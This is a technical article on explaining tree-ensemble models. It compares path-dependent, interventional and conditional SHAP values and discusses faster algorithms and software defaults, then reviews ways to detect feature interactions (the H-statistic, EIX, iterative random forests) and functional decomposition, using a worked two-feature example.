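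Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives X1 about twice as much credit as X2 under tree A, but gives X2 more than one and a half times as much as X1 under tree B. The order reverses only in this quarter of the square, which holds 27% of the rows, but that is enough to change the overall ranking. The mean absolute attribution over all rows is 0.331 for X1 and 0.260 for X2 under tree A, and 0.275 for X1 and 0.315 for X2 under tree B.

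Filom and colleagues built this example in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* to demonstrate a failure of implementation invariance. Interventional and conditional values cannot fail this way because they depend only on the function and the data distribution. Training could produce either tree, and, as with gain, adding more boosted trees would not average out the difference.

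### Where the weights go wrong

All four rows of the table average the same leaf values and differ only in the weights. Suppose we know that X1 is below 0 and need the chance that X2 is below 0 too. The interventional answer is 34%, the share of all 100 rows with X2 below 0. The conditional answer is 55%, the share among just the 60 rows with X1 below 0. Tree A tests X2 at the root, where all 100 rows are present, so its cover gives 34%. Tree B tests X2 after X1, so its cover gives 55%.

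The opposite happens when the only known fact is that X2 is above 0. The chance that X1 is below 0 is then 60% by the interventional method and 41% by the conditional one. Tree A gives 41% and tree B gives 60%. Each tree therefore combines one interventional average with one conditional average, and the order of its tests determines when it uses each.

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, state the general problem. A row reaches a leaf if it passes tests $A_1, A_2, \dots$ in turn. If the features in $S$ are known, the correct conditional chance of passing test $i$ on an unknown feature is the left side below, but TreeSHAP uses the right side:

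$$P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1},\, x_S) \quad \text{against} \quad P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1})$$

The cover at a node reflects only the tests above it. A known feature can therefore influence the weights below its test but not above it. Zhou and colleagues propose training a small classifier at each split to predict the branch from the known features. This brings the weights closer to the conditional ones but requires many extra models.

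If the features are independent, all these weights agree. The exception is an xgboost classifier, where they can still differ because cover weights each row by $p(1-p)$ instead of counting all rows equally.

Papers disagree on what the path-dependent method approximates. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, while Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation to partial dependence, which is interventional. In the running example, each description is right about one of the two averages. But both path-dependent values for X1, −0.490 and −0.287, fall outside the range between the interventional value (−0.395) and the conditional value (−0.382).

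### An error that more data does not remove

Liu and colleagues prove the same inconsistency with a more symmetrical pair of trees. Their model returns 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both features are low in 20% of rows, both are high in 60%, and each mixed combination occurs in 10%. The mean prediction is 7, so the attributions for a row with both features low must sum to 3. The two features play the same role in the function and the data, so each should get 1.5, as it does with both interventional and conditional values.

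Path-dependent TreeSHAP attributes 4.25 to the feature that the tree tests first and −1.25 to the other. When only the first feature is known to be low, two thirds of the remaining rows also have a low second feature, and the average prediction is 5. When only the second is known to be low, TreeSHAP weights low values of the first by their share of all rows, 30%, and the average is −0.5. A tree that tests the features in the opposite order makes the same predictions, but the attributions are swapped. The same feature can therefore appear to raise or lower the prediction, depending on which tree the training produced.

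A larger training set does not remove this error. As the number of rows grows, the shares stored in the tree converge to the true probabilities, and the first feature's attribution converges to 4.25.

Liu and colleagues found the same in a simulation with fitted xgboost models. They drew two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.3, compared with 0.54 for the signs in the running example, and set the outcome to $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ plus noise. They then tuned and fitted models on 500 or 5,000 rows, 100 times each, and measured how far the attributions of $x_1$ fell from the model's interventional values under the true distribution. The error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink with more data, while that of their own method, FastPD, shrank substantially with more background rows.

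With uncorrelated features, path-dependent TreeSHAP was reliable but less accurate than FastPD, because the weights at each split come only from the training rows that reached it, and few rows may reach splits deep in a tree. It did noticeably worse with eight features and pairwise correlations of 0.7.

Liu and colleagues fitted xgboost models to 96 public data sets and measured the importance of the leading main effects and interactions. In 33 data sets, cover-weighted averages gave importances that differed by more than 30% from those based on all background rows. The number fell to 9 with 100 random background rows and to 18 with 50. The comparison used importances for the whole model, so it doesn't measure how often the top reason for a single prediction would change. It suggests, though, that a small random sample is usually a better source of weights than cover.

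### Which average should an explainer target?

When features are dependent, path-dependent values match neither conditional nor interventional SHAP values, and researchers disagree about which of those two is the right target. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages and approximated these with interventional averages. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional averages are the correct target and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages better is a mistake.

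Their argument separates the features of a person from the inputs of a program. Someone can type a different income into a scoring program without changing the applicant's savings, or even the applicant's income. In the terms of causal inference, this is an intervention on the program's input, and it leaves the distribution of the other inputs as it was. Writing $do(\cdot)$ for an intervention, they get

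$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right side is the interventional average. It requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world, because the only causal claim is that a program's inputs determine its output.

Janzing and colleagues also regard it as a plain error that conditional averages can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

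Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They use the example of a bank refusing a loan to argue for interventional values. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their means one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, though, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the change the test measures.

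Chen and colleagues support conditional values with the example of a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took gene expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. This is a good reason to spread credit over correlated features if the aim is to choose genes for further experiments. But they could also spread the credit by fitting an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and keeping the interventional values. A researcher can therefore spread credit by changing the model and still use explanations that are faithful to it.

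Conditional values can also help audit the model itself. Using health survey data, Chen and colleagues found that these values gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it, because it was correlated with features the model did include. An auditor could use the same effect to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. They note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find such proxies.

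Both targets have problems. The interventional target uses unrealistic rows, and the conditional target requires extra modelling. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and point out that conditional values also depend on which features are counted. If we add a third column to the running example that is an exact copy of X2 and that neither tree uses, the conditional value of X1 moves from −0.382 to −0.452, although the model has not changed. This happens because X1 now comes after X2 or its copy in two thirds of the orders instead of half. The interventional value stays at −0.395.

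*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes another approach, in which an intervention on one feature can also change others. If a higher income would lead to more savings, income gets some credit for the effect of savings. Calculating this credit requires a causal diagram of the features. When two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the causal values are the same as the interventional ones. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead tries to combine conditional and interventional values in one decomposition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the matter as controversial.

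For fidelity to a fitted model, I think Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. The copied column shows that a conditional value can change even when the model doesn't. The strongest objection, that interventional values rely on unrealistic rows, is a reason to report how the model behaves on those rows rather than to credit features it ignores. These arguments don't support path-dependent values, which are neither conditional nor interventional.

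### What speaks for path-dependent values

The most obvious advantage of path-dependent TreeSHAP is speed. Liu and colleagues explained an xgboost model's predictions for 8,000 rows, using a model with 20 trees of depth five. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds, while interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds with the same 8,000 rows as background data.

The method also needs only the model file and the row to explain. This helps when, for example, an auditor has a lender's model but no permission to see past applicants' records, or a hospital cannot share patient data with the people who maintain its software. Because the method draws no background sample, it always gives the same attributions for the same model and row.

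Another argument for the method, that it should stay closer to the data than interventional methods because it never makes up a row, is only partly right. It does average only over leaves that training rows reached, weighted by how many reached them. But suppose again that tree B's corner leaf, with X1 above 0 and X2 below 0, had learned to return 4 from its single training row. If we know only that X2 is below 0, the method still weights the two branches of tree B's first test by 60 and 40, so the average is 0.60 × 2.03 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.818, the same as the interventional average. Among the 34 real rows with X2 below 0, the average would be 2.088. Path-dependent weighting avoids the nearly empty corner when only X1 is known but not when only X2 is, again because tree B tests X1 first.

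These advantages may justify using the method for a first look at a model, particularly if its features are nearly independent. They are weaker reasons to use it when someone will act on how it ranks the features.

### Cheaper interventional values

Using background data fixes the problem, but doubling the number of background rows doubles the running time of ordinary interventional TreeSHAP and reduces the typical sampling error by only about 30%. Liu and colleagues also report that the Python package shap uses at most 100 background rows, although SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. Users who supply more than 100 should check how many the package keeps.

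#### FastPD

FastPD, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, avoids comparing every explained row with every background row by passing the background data through each tree once. At every leaf, it counts the rows that would arrive if one ignored the tests on some of the features, and it does this for every subset of the features on the path. These are the counts for tree A with the usual 100 rows:

| Leaf of tree A | Ignoring nothing | Ignoring X1 | Ignoring X2 | Ignoring both |
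|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 34 | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 27 | 66 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 39 | 66 | 40 | 100 |

To find an average, FastPD takes the leaves that the explained row could reach given its known features, and weights each by the count that ignores those features. If X2 is known to be above 0, the leaves with values 1 and 2 remain, and the column that ignores X2 gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.400. If X1 is known to be below 0, the leaves with values 2.03 and 1 remain, and the column that ignores X1 gives 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350. Both results are the interventional averages. Tree A does not store the counts of 60 and 40, because they depend on how many of the 34 rows in its first leaf have X1 below 0.

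Once FastPD has the counts, it no longer needs the background rows. For a tree of depth $D$ that splits on $F$ different features, with $n_b$ background rows and $n_e$ rows to explain, the running time is at most about

$$O\bigl(2^{D+F}(n_b + n_e)\bigr)$$

so the numbers of rows add instead of multiplying. In the test with 8,000 rows, FastPD took 1.26 seconds, against 295 for interventional TreeSHAP. An algorithm that Zern and others published in 2023 was about as fast, but it returns only attributions, whereas FastPD also returns the averages behind them.

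FastPD handles deep trees poorly because the number of counts at a leaf doubles with each additional feature on the path, from 32 for five features to 65,536 for 16. When using all the data takes too much computation, Liu and colleagues suggest calculating the averages with 100 background rows and again with 200, and using the smaller sample if the results closely match.

#### A formula for CatBoost

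For some trees, the model file already contains all the counts needed to compute the interventional averages. Tree B is an example. Like CatBoost's default trees, it applies the same test across each level. Its leaf counts of 33, 27, 1 and 39 give 34 rows with X2 below 0 (33 + 1) and 60 with X1 below 0 (33 + 27). Path-dependent TreeSHAP explains tree B incorrectly even though the right weights are in the file.

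Filom and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. If the explained row falls in leaf $a$ of a tree, the attribution of feature $i$ is a sum over pairs of leaves:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{b,u} c_b\, p_u\, \omega_i(a,b,u)$$

Here $c_b$ is the value of leaf $b$, and $p_u$ is the share of training rows in leaf $u$. A pair counts only if, for each feature, $b$ agrees with $a$ or with $u$ on that feature's tests. Let $s$ be the number of features on which $b$ agrees only with $a$, and $t$ the number on which it agrees only with $u$. The weight $\omega_i$ is $(s-1)!\,t!/(s+t)!$ if feature $i$ is one of the $s$ features, $-s!\,(t-1)!/(s+t)!$ if it is one of the $t$ features, and 0 otherwise. These are the weights of interventional TreeSHAP, with each leaf $u$ representing all the training rows that reached it.

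Every row in a leaf gets the same attributions from that tree, so the software can calculate them once per leaf and then look them up. For a particle-collision model with 1,000 trees of depth eight, calculating them for the leaves took 51 seconds on a single thread, and explaining 100 rows then took 0.068 seconds. All 10 million training rows served as background data. In theory, each additional level of depth multiplies the computation for the leaves by about six, but CatBoost's documentation recommends depths of only six to ten.

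The formula doesn't apply directly to xgboost. Adding tests can make any tree symmetrical, but the new leaves need row counts that the file may not contain. For example, adding a test of X1 to the first branch of tree A would produce the same four regions as tree B, but the split of the 34 rows into 33 and 1 would still have to come from the data.

### Defaults and refusal notices

Many users never choose between these methods and rely on the software's default. In the shap package, the tree explainer has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47. According to SHAP's documentation, this setting computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Supplying background data therefore changes what the attributions mean.

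XGBoost's built-in attributions are path-dependent. XGBoost's *Prediction* says the library calculates them with Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues describe as a reformulation of path-dependent TreeSHAP. Both algorithms compute the same quantity, so trees A and B would still get different attributions.

The difference could change the reasons a lender gives in a loan-refusal notice. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the card issuer Discover, cite the US law that requires these notices, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as a reason for their study. Suppose the running example predicts a credit score from payment history (X1) and income (X2), and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 1.5. The notice to an applicant who scores 1 would give the main reason as payment history if training had produced tree A, or income if it had produced tree B. Routine retraining could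 replace one tree with the other, changing the stated reason without changing any applicant's score.

A lender can avoid this by passing the xgboost model to shap together with a large, fixed set of background rows.

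## Finding interactions by querying the model or by reading its splits

A refusal notice that ranks payment history and income doesn't show how the effect of one depends on the other. In the running example, moving X1 from below 0 to above 0 adds 1 to the output if X2 is above 0 and nothing if X2 is below 0. This is an interaction, the part of the features' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. The H-statistic measures interactions from a model's predictions, while EIX and iterative random forests search for them in the order and grouping of the trees' splits.

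### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from partial dependence, the average prediction with some features fixed. If features $j$ and $k$ do not interact, the partial dependence of the pair, $F_{jk}$, is the sum of the separate curves $F_j$ and $F_k$. The H-statistic measures how far it departs from that sum over the $n$ rows of data:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

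Before using the formula, one subtracts from each function its own mean over the data. With only two features, $F_{jk}$ is the prediction itself, so the running example needs only four rows of arithmetic:

| X1 | X2 | Share of rows | Prediction | X1 curve | X2 curve | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | below 0 | 0.33 | 0.290 | −0.264 | 0.416 | 0.138 |
| above 0 | below 0 | 0.01 | 0.290 | 0.396 | 0.416 | −0.522 |
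| below 0 | above 0 | 0.27 | −0.740 | −0.264 | −0.214 | −0.262 |
| above 0 | above 0 | 0.39 | 0.260 | 0.396 | −0.214 | 0.078 |

The average square is 0.030 for the last column and 0.203 for the predictions, so H² is about 0.15. Trees A and B get the same value because the calculation uses only predictions and data. Some software, including the R package gbm, reports H, which would be 0.38 here, rather than H².

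A second version, $H_j^2$, tests whether feature $j$ interacts with any other feature. It compares the full prediction with the sum of $F_j$ and the joint partial dependence on all the other features. A third version tests whether three features interact jointly, beyond their pairwise interactions.

Calculating these statistics for one pair of features takes up to $3n^2$ predictions, because each partial dependence function needs a value at each of the $n$ rows, and each value is an average over $n$ rows. For the 14,999 rows of the employee model, that is 675 million predictions. The R package *hstats*, which calculates these statistics, therefore uses 500 random rows by default, which reduces the number to 750,000. All 171 pairs of the employee model's 19 columns would still take 47.5 million. The package first calculates $H_j^2$ for every feature and then tests pairs only among the few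 features with the highest values.

The computing time is tolerable for a small model. The package took two seconds on a laptop for a six-feature xgboost model of Miami house prices. Interactions accounted for about 10% of the variation in the predictions. The clearest was between a house's age and its distance from the ocean, with age having a weaker effect on the price of houses near the water.

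### Where H misleads

Using 500 rows instead of all of them adds sampling noise, and *hstats* warns that the estimates are typically not very robust. The noise is modest in the running example, where the standard deviation of H² would be about 0.011 between samples of 500 rows and 0.025 between samples of 100. Nearly half of that variance comes from differences in how many sampled rows fall in the corner with 1% of the data.

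H² can also be high when the interaction is tiny, because it is a share of the pair's joint effect. Suppose two independent features have mean 0 and variance 1, and a model multiplies them by $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and their product by $\beta_3$. Then

$$H^2 = \frac{\beta_3^2}{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2}$$

With coefficients of 1 for both main effects and 0.5 for the interaction, H² is 0.11. With 0.01 for both main effects and 0.02 for the interaction, H² is 0.67, although the interaction is 25 times smaller. If the model uses neither feature, the ratio is 0/0. Ridgeway (2026) warns in *Generalized Boosted Regression Models*, the gbm manual, that H is unstable when the main effects are weak and that rounding errors can then push it above 1. In such cases, the same calculation in the machine-learning platform H2O returns "not a number", according to RDocumentation's *h2o.h*.

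The simplest remedy, suggested in *hstats*, is to leave out the denominator and report the square root of the average squared remainder. This value is in the units of the prediction and can be compared between pairs. In the running example it is 0.17. Another option, from Friedman and Popescu, is to divide by the variance of the whole prediction instead of the pair's.

The most serious weakness comes from partial dependence itself, which averages over combinations of features that hardly occur. Suppose that tree B's corner leaf, with X1 above 0 and X2 below 0, had learned a different value from its single training row:

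- If the leaf returned 3.03 instead of 2.03, crossing 0 would always add 1 for X1 and subtract 1.03 for X2. The function would have no interaction, and H² would be 0.
- If the leaf returned 8, H² would be 1.25. A share of variation above 100% is possible because, with dependent features, the leftover part can overlap with the two curves and partly cancel them.

One row in 100 therefore determines whether this model has an interaction. H² correctly describes the fitted function in each case, but the data barely support any of the results. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the general problem with hospitals that buy good ultrasound devices only if they have staff trained to use them. If no hospital has the devices without the staff, no analysis of the data can show whether one changes the effect of the other.

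Software that estimates partial dependence from the cover stored in the trees introduces a further error. Ridgeway's package computes its partial dependence plots this way, with a weighted walk down the trees, and Liu and colleagues show that the resulting averages depend on a tree's structure. In the running example, these averages would give an H² of 0.26 instead of 0.15 for both trees. The two trees agree only by coincidence. For the version of the function with 3.03 in the corner, which has no interaction, H² would be 0.32.

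#### Interactions in the model and in the world

A high H² shows that the fitted model has an interaction, but the process that generated the data may not have one. If two features are highly correlated, a model can fit a curved effect of one of them almost as well by combining both. Friedman and Popescu call the result a spurious interaction and propose a test for it. They fit an additive model built from single-split trees, shuffle its residuals among the rows, and add them back to its predictions. This creates an artificial outcome with no interactions and leaves the features unchanged. They then refit the full model to that outcome and calculate H again. Repeating the shuffling and refitting shows how large H tends to be when the outcome has no interactions.

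They tried the test on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, of which eight affected the outcome. By comparing the results with those from ten artificial data sets, they found both true interactions, one among the first three features and one between the fourth and fifth, and no others. This was a favourable case because the features were independent and the interactions strong. They note that real functions seldom divide so sharply.

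A researcher looking for effects in the data needs this test and must refit the model each time. A lender explaining one deployed model can skip it, because even a spurious interaction affects its applicants' scores.

### How EIX reads parent and child splits

EIX is an R package that looks for interactions in the trees of an xgboost or LightGBM model. *Explain Interactions in 'XGBoost'* (Maksymiuk, Karbowiak and Biecek, 2026) describes two tables that the package produces. The first lists every pair of splits in which one (the child) is directly below the other (the parent), and adds up the children's gains for each ordered pair of features. The second keeps only the pairs in which the child tests a different feature and has a higher gain than its parent. EIX treats these pairs as interactions.

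For the employee model, Karbowiak prints both tables. The numbers in brackets count the occurrences:

| Parent | Child | Gain, all pairs | Gain, kept as interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfaction_level | time_spend_company | 4,025.9 (4) | 1,903.2 (2) |
| satisfaction_level | number_project | 3,140.6 (3) | 475.4 (1) |
| satisfaction_level | satisfaction_level | 910.0 (7) | none |
| last_evaluation | satisfaction_level | 871.0 (6) | 706.4 (4) |
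| last_evaluation | average_montly_hours | 694.8 (1) | 694.8 (1) |
| last_evaluation | number_project | 610.4 (2) | 603.4 (1) |

The first tree accounts for much of the drop in the top two rows. Its root splits on satisfaction with a gain of 4,302, while the splits below it, on years at the company and number of projects, have gains of 1,770 and 1,224. Neither gain exceeds the root's, so the rule discards both pairs in this tree. After filtering, the pair of satisfaction and number of projects falls from second place to fifth, behind two pairs that each come from a single split in one of the 50 trees.

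The package's lollipop plot shows the same comparison for the whole model. The horizontal axis lists the trees, and each split is a point whose height is its gain and whose shape marks its depth. A red line joins the roots. A deeper point above a shallower one in the same tree indicates an interaction. In the first tree, both lower splits lie below the red line. The plot also quickly shows which trees contribute the most gain.

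#### The waterfall for one prediction

For xgboost models, EIX can also break down a single prediction. It assigns credit as the Saabas method does, except that the credit for a split flagged by the rule goes to the pair instead of the child feature alone.

Karbowiak explains the model's prediction for the ninth employee in the data, who has a satisfaction level of 0.89 and five years at the company. The largest contributions to the log-odds of leaving are 1.818 for the last evaluation, 1.270 for years at the company, and 0.764 for the pair of satisfaction and years at the company. A pair can appear twice, once in each order. Last evaluation followed by monthly hours contributes 0.215, while monthly hours followed by last evaluation contributes −0.164. The model's function has no such order, so a reader has to add the two entries, which gives 0.051.

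The waterfall's final score may also be wrong. An earlier release of the package assumes a starting probability of 0.5, but this model's is about 0.238, or −1.164 in log-odds. The waterfall shows an intercept of −0.240 and a final score of 3.164, which suggests that it leaves out the starting log-odds. If so, the model's actual score is about 2.0, and the predicted probability of leaving is 0.88 instead of 0.96.

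### Does a larger child gain mean an interaction?

There is a good argument for the rule under restrictive conditions. Suppose that a tree minimises squared error, picks the best split at every node, and fits a target that is a sum of separate effects of independent features. A node holds $n$ rows, and the best split on X2 there would reduce the variance by $V_2$, for a gain of $nV_2$. The tree chose X1 instead, so the gain of X1 must be at least $nV_2$. Splitting on X1 leaves the distribution and effect of X2 unchanged in each branch, because the features are independent and their effects simply add up. In a branch with a share $q$ of the rows, a split on X2 therefore has an expected gain of

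$$q\,nV_2 \;\le\; nV_2 \;\le\; \text{gain of the parent}$$

Under these conditions, a child split with a clearly higher gain than its parent indicates an interaction. In a finite sample, noise can still reverse the order of the two gains, especially in late trees, where both are small.

The argument fails when features are dependent, because X2 then no longer stays unchanged in each branch. In the running example with 3.03 in the corner, X1 raises the output, X2 lowers it, and the two tend to be high together, so their effects partly mask each other. A split on X1 alone has a gain of 0.051 per row. After that split, the effect of X2 is no longer masked, and the larger of the two splits on X2 has a gain of 0.158, so the rule flags an interaction even though the function has none.

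The rule also misses real interactions. In the employee model's first tree, having fewer than three projects raises the score by 0.77 for dissatisfied employees and has no effect on the rest. That difference is an interaction within the tree, but the rule drops it because satisfaction itself has a large gain. In a more extreme example, two independent features are each high in half the rows. Moving X1 from low to high raises the output from −2 to 2 when X2 is high, but the output is always 0 when X2 is low. The root splits on X1 with a gain of 1 per row, and each split on X2 below it has a gain of 0.5, so the rule detects no interaction even though the interaction accounts for half the function's variation.

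| Function | H² | Share of total gain flagged as interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, tree A | 0.15 | 79% |
| Running example, tree B | 0.15 | 78% |
| Running example with 3.03 in the corner | 0 | 72% |
| X1 has an effect only when X2 is high | 0.50 | 0% |

In the first two rows, EIX correctly reports that X1 and X2 interact, though it lists the pair in opposite orders for the two trees. The flagged gain greatly overstates the interaction because it includes the child's own effect. In tree A, X1 raises the prediction by 0.66 averaged over X2, and the gain from a split on X1 includes that effect. The flag is weak evidence even here, since in the third row, changing one data row in 100 removes the interaction but barely changes the flagged share.

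Maksymiuk and colleagues warn that, in the unfiltered list, a pair's gain can be high because of the child alone. They recommend the rule as the remedy, but it only determines which children count and doesn't remove their separate effects from the total.

#### Classifiers and later trees

Two of the argument's conditions usually fail in xgboost even when the features are independent. The argument requires squared error, but EIX's example is a classifier, which adds effects on the log-odds scale. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each true for half the rows, and the log-odds are −6 plus 4 for each feature that is true. The features don't interact on this scale, but the probability is about 0.002 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.88 with both. The first tree is fitted to the differences between the outcomes and a constant starting probability, so one of its child splits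 would have 1.5 times the gain of its parent, and the rule would flag the pair.

The argument also applies only to the first tree in a boosted model. If that tree splits on X2 in only one branch of its X1 split, it removes more of the effect of X2 in that branch than in the other. The residuals then contain an interaction that the original target lacks, and the splits of later trees may reflect it.

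According to *Diversity Forests*, most methods that mine ordinary tree ensembles for interactions are poor at distinguishing pairs of features that interact from pairs in which both features merely have strong effects of their own. Similarly, *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) points out that an ensemble rule that combines several features may reflect only the separate effects of correlated features.

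Some interactions may never enter the trees, because a greedy algorithm chooses one feature at a time, and splitting first on a feature that matters only in combination with another brings no immediate improvement. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* reports simulations in which the chance of detecting a genetic variant depended mainly on its separate effect. Detection also declined as the number of variables grew, and it declined faster for interacting variants. In the simulations in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* (Wright, Ziegler and König, 2016), the forests' version of gain picked up features that acted through interactions in most scenarios, but strong separate effects of other features masked them. The study distinguishes picking up such a feature from identifying the interaction itself, which is harder and is what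 EIX attempts.

### Combinations that recur across forests

EIX can rank a pair highly on the strength of one split in one tree. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, keep a combination of features only if it recurs across many trees and many resampled data sets. Their method has three steps:

1. It trains a series of random forests. Each forest favours features that had a high importance in the one before, so that the same useful features keep appearing near the top of the trees.
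2. It records the set of features on the path that each row takes through each tree of the last forest. It then draws several of these sets at random from one class and keeps only the features that they all share.
3. It repeats the search on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples, which are data sets drawn with replacement from the original rows. A combination's stability score is the share of samples in which the search returns it.

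The second step can find large combinations without testing each one. With the default of five draws, a combination on 80% of a class's paths remains in a given intersection about 33% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a combination on 30% of the paths. These probabilities don't depend on the combination's size. In some simulations, the method recovered a full eight-feature rule where an ordinary forest rarely recovered combinations of more than two features.

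Basu and colleagues also applied the method to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos, to predict which ones act as enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. The method returned 20 pairs of proteins in more than half of the bootstrap samples, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of them. This is encouraging, but how strongly it supports the method depends on how many of the other possible pairs had also been reported.

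Recurrence guards against accidents of sampling, but it doesn't distinguish an interaction from two strong separate effects. If two features both matter, a deep tree will usually test both on the same path, whether or not they interact. In the running example, 66% of rows pass tests of both features in tree A, and all rows do in tree B. Tree B would have the same paths if the corner value were 3.03, which would remove the interaction. Resampling would return the pair repeatedly in either case. Unlike EIX, the method treats each path as an unordered set, so it doesn't matter which feature comes first.

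Basu and colleagues therefore also looked at the outcomes for the combinations they found. For three of the proteins, they plotted the share of sequences that were active enhancers against the levels of two of the proteins, separately for sequences with low and high levels of the third. When the third was low, the share stayed below about 10% whatever the levels of the other two. When all three were high, it reached 60%. This pattern is much better evidence of an interaction than shared paths are.

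The method trains its own forests, so its results describe patterns in the data rather than a lender's existing xgboost model. One could run the path search on that model's trees, but resampling would still require retraining.

For a fixed model, the splits are most useful for ruling out interactions. Friedman and Popescu note that two features can interact only if the model has rules containing both. If no path in any tree tests both features, they cannot interact on the raw score scale, because each leaf's contribution depends on at most one of them. The employee model uses at most 11 of its 19 columns, so at most 55 of the 171 pairs need examining, and the paths will exclude some of those. An engineer can then run the predictions that H requires for only the remaining pairs.

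## Separating main effects from interactions in a tree ensemble

The H-statistic gives one number per pair of features for the whole model. A lender explaining a refusal needs to know how much of one applicant's score comes from payment history alone, how much from income alone, and how much from the combination. A functional decomposition supplies these amounts. It writes the model as a constant plus one function for each feature, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on:

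$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_i m_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

The functions of a single feature are the main effects, and the rest are interactions. There is one term for each subset of features.

The sum alone does not determine the terms, because one can add any function of $x_1$ to $m_1$ and subtract it from $m_{12}$. Liu and colleagues settle the matter with partial dependence. For every set $S$, the terms that involve only features in $S$ must add up to $v(S)$, the average prediction when one knows those features. For two features this gives

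$$m_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad m_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the first section's example, the average prediction was 5 with nothing known, 10 with only one feature known, 3 with only the other known, and 12 with both known. The main effects are therefore 5 and −2. Without an interaction, knowing both features would give 8, so the pair term is 4.

A Shapley value merges these terms. If one reveals the features one at a time, a pair term appears only with the second feature of the pair, and each feature comes second in half of the orders. A triple term appears with the last of its three features. So each feature gets half of every pair term it belongs to and a third of every triple:

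$$\varphi_i = m_i + \tfrac12\sum_j m_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{j<k} m_{ijk} + \dots$$

In the example, the first feature's attribution is 5 + 2 = 7 and the second's is −2 + 2 = 0. The second is zero because its main effect of −2 cancels its half of the pair term of 4.

### What one number per feature hides

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with the function $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. If the two features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the curve for $x_2$ is flat at zero. The slope of the prediction in $x_1$ is actually $1 + 2x_2$, which is 3 when $x_2$ is 1 and −1 when $x_2$ is −1, but someone who saw only these plots would conclude that $x_2$ has no effect.

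The Shapley values are $x_1 + x_1x_2$ for the first feature and $x_1x_2$ for the second. They do credit $x_2$, but they conceal something else:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Main effect of $x_1$ | Pair term | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Change if $x_1$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The attribution of $x_1$ is 1 in every row, although raising $x_1$ would have a different effect in each. The rows differ in their main effect and pair term.

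### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to separate the two kinds of effect for a single prediction. The calculation takes the amount by which knowing feature $j$ changes the contribution of feature $i$, and averages it over the sets $S$ of other features that one might already know:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

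The results form a matrix. Each pair of features has two off-diagonal cells, and each cell holds half of $I_{ij}$. The diagonal holds the rest of each feature's Shapley value, so each row sums to that value.

With trees of depth two, the diagonal contains exactly the main effects. Deeper trees can have terms for three or more features, and the matrix has no cells for these terms. A term for $s$ features adds $1/s$ of its value to each feature's Shapley value, but half of its value to the off-diagonal cells in that feature's row. The difference is added to the diagonal, and for a triple it is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac16$ of the term's value. The diagonal entry for age, which is meant to be its main effect, can therefore differ between two people of the same age.

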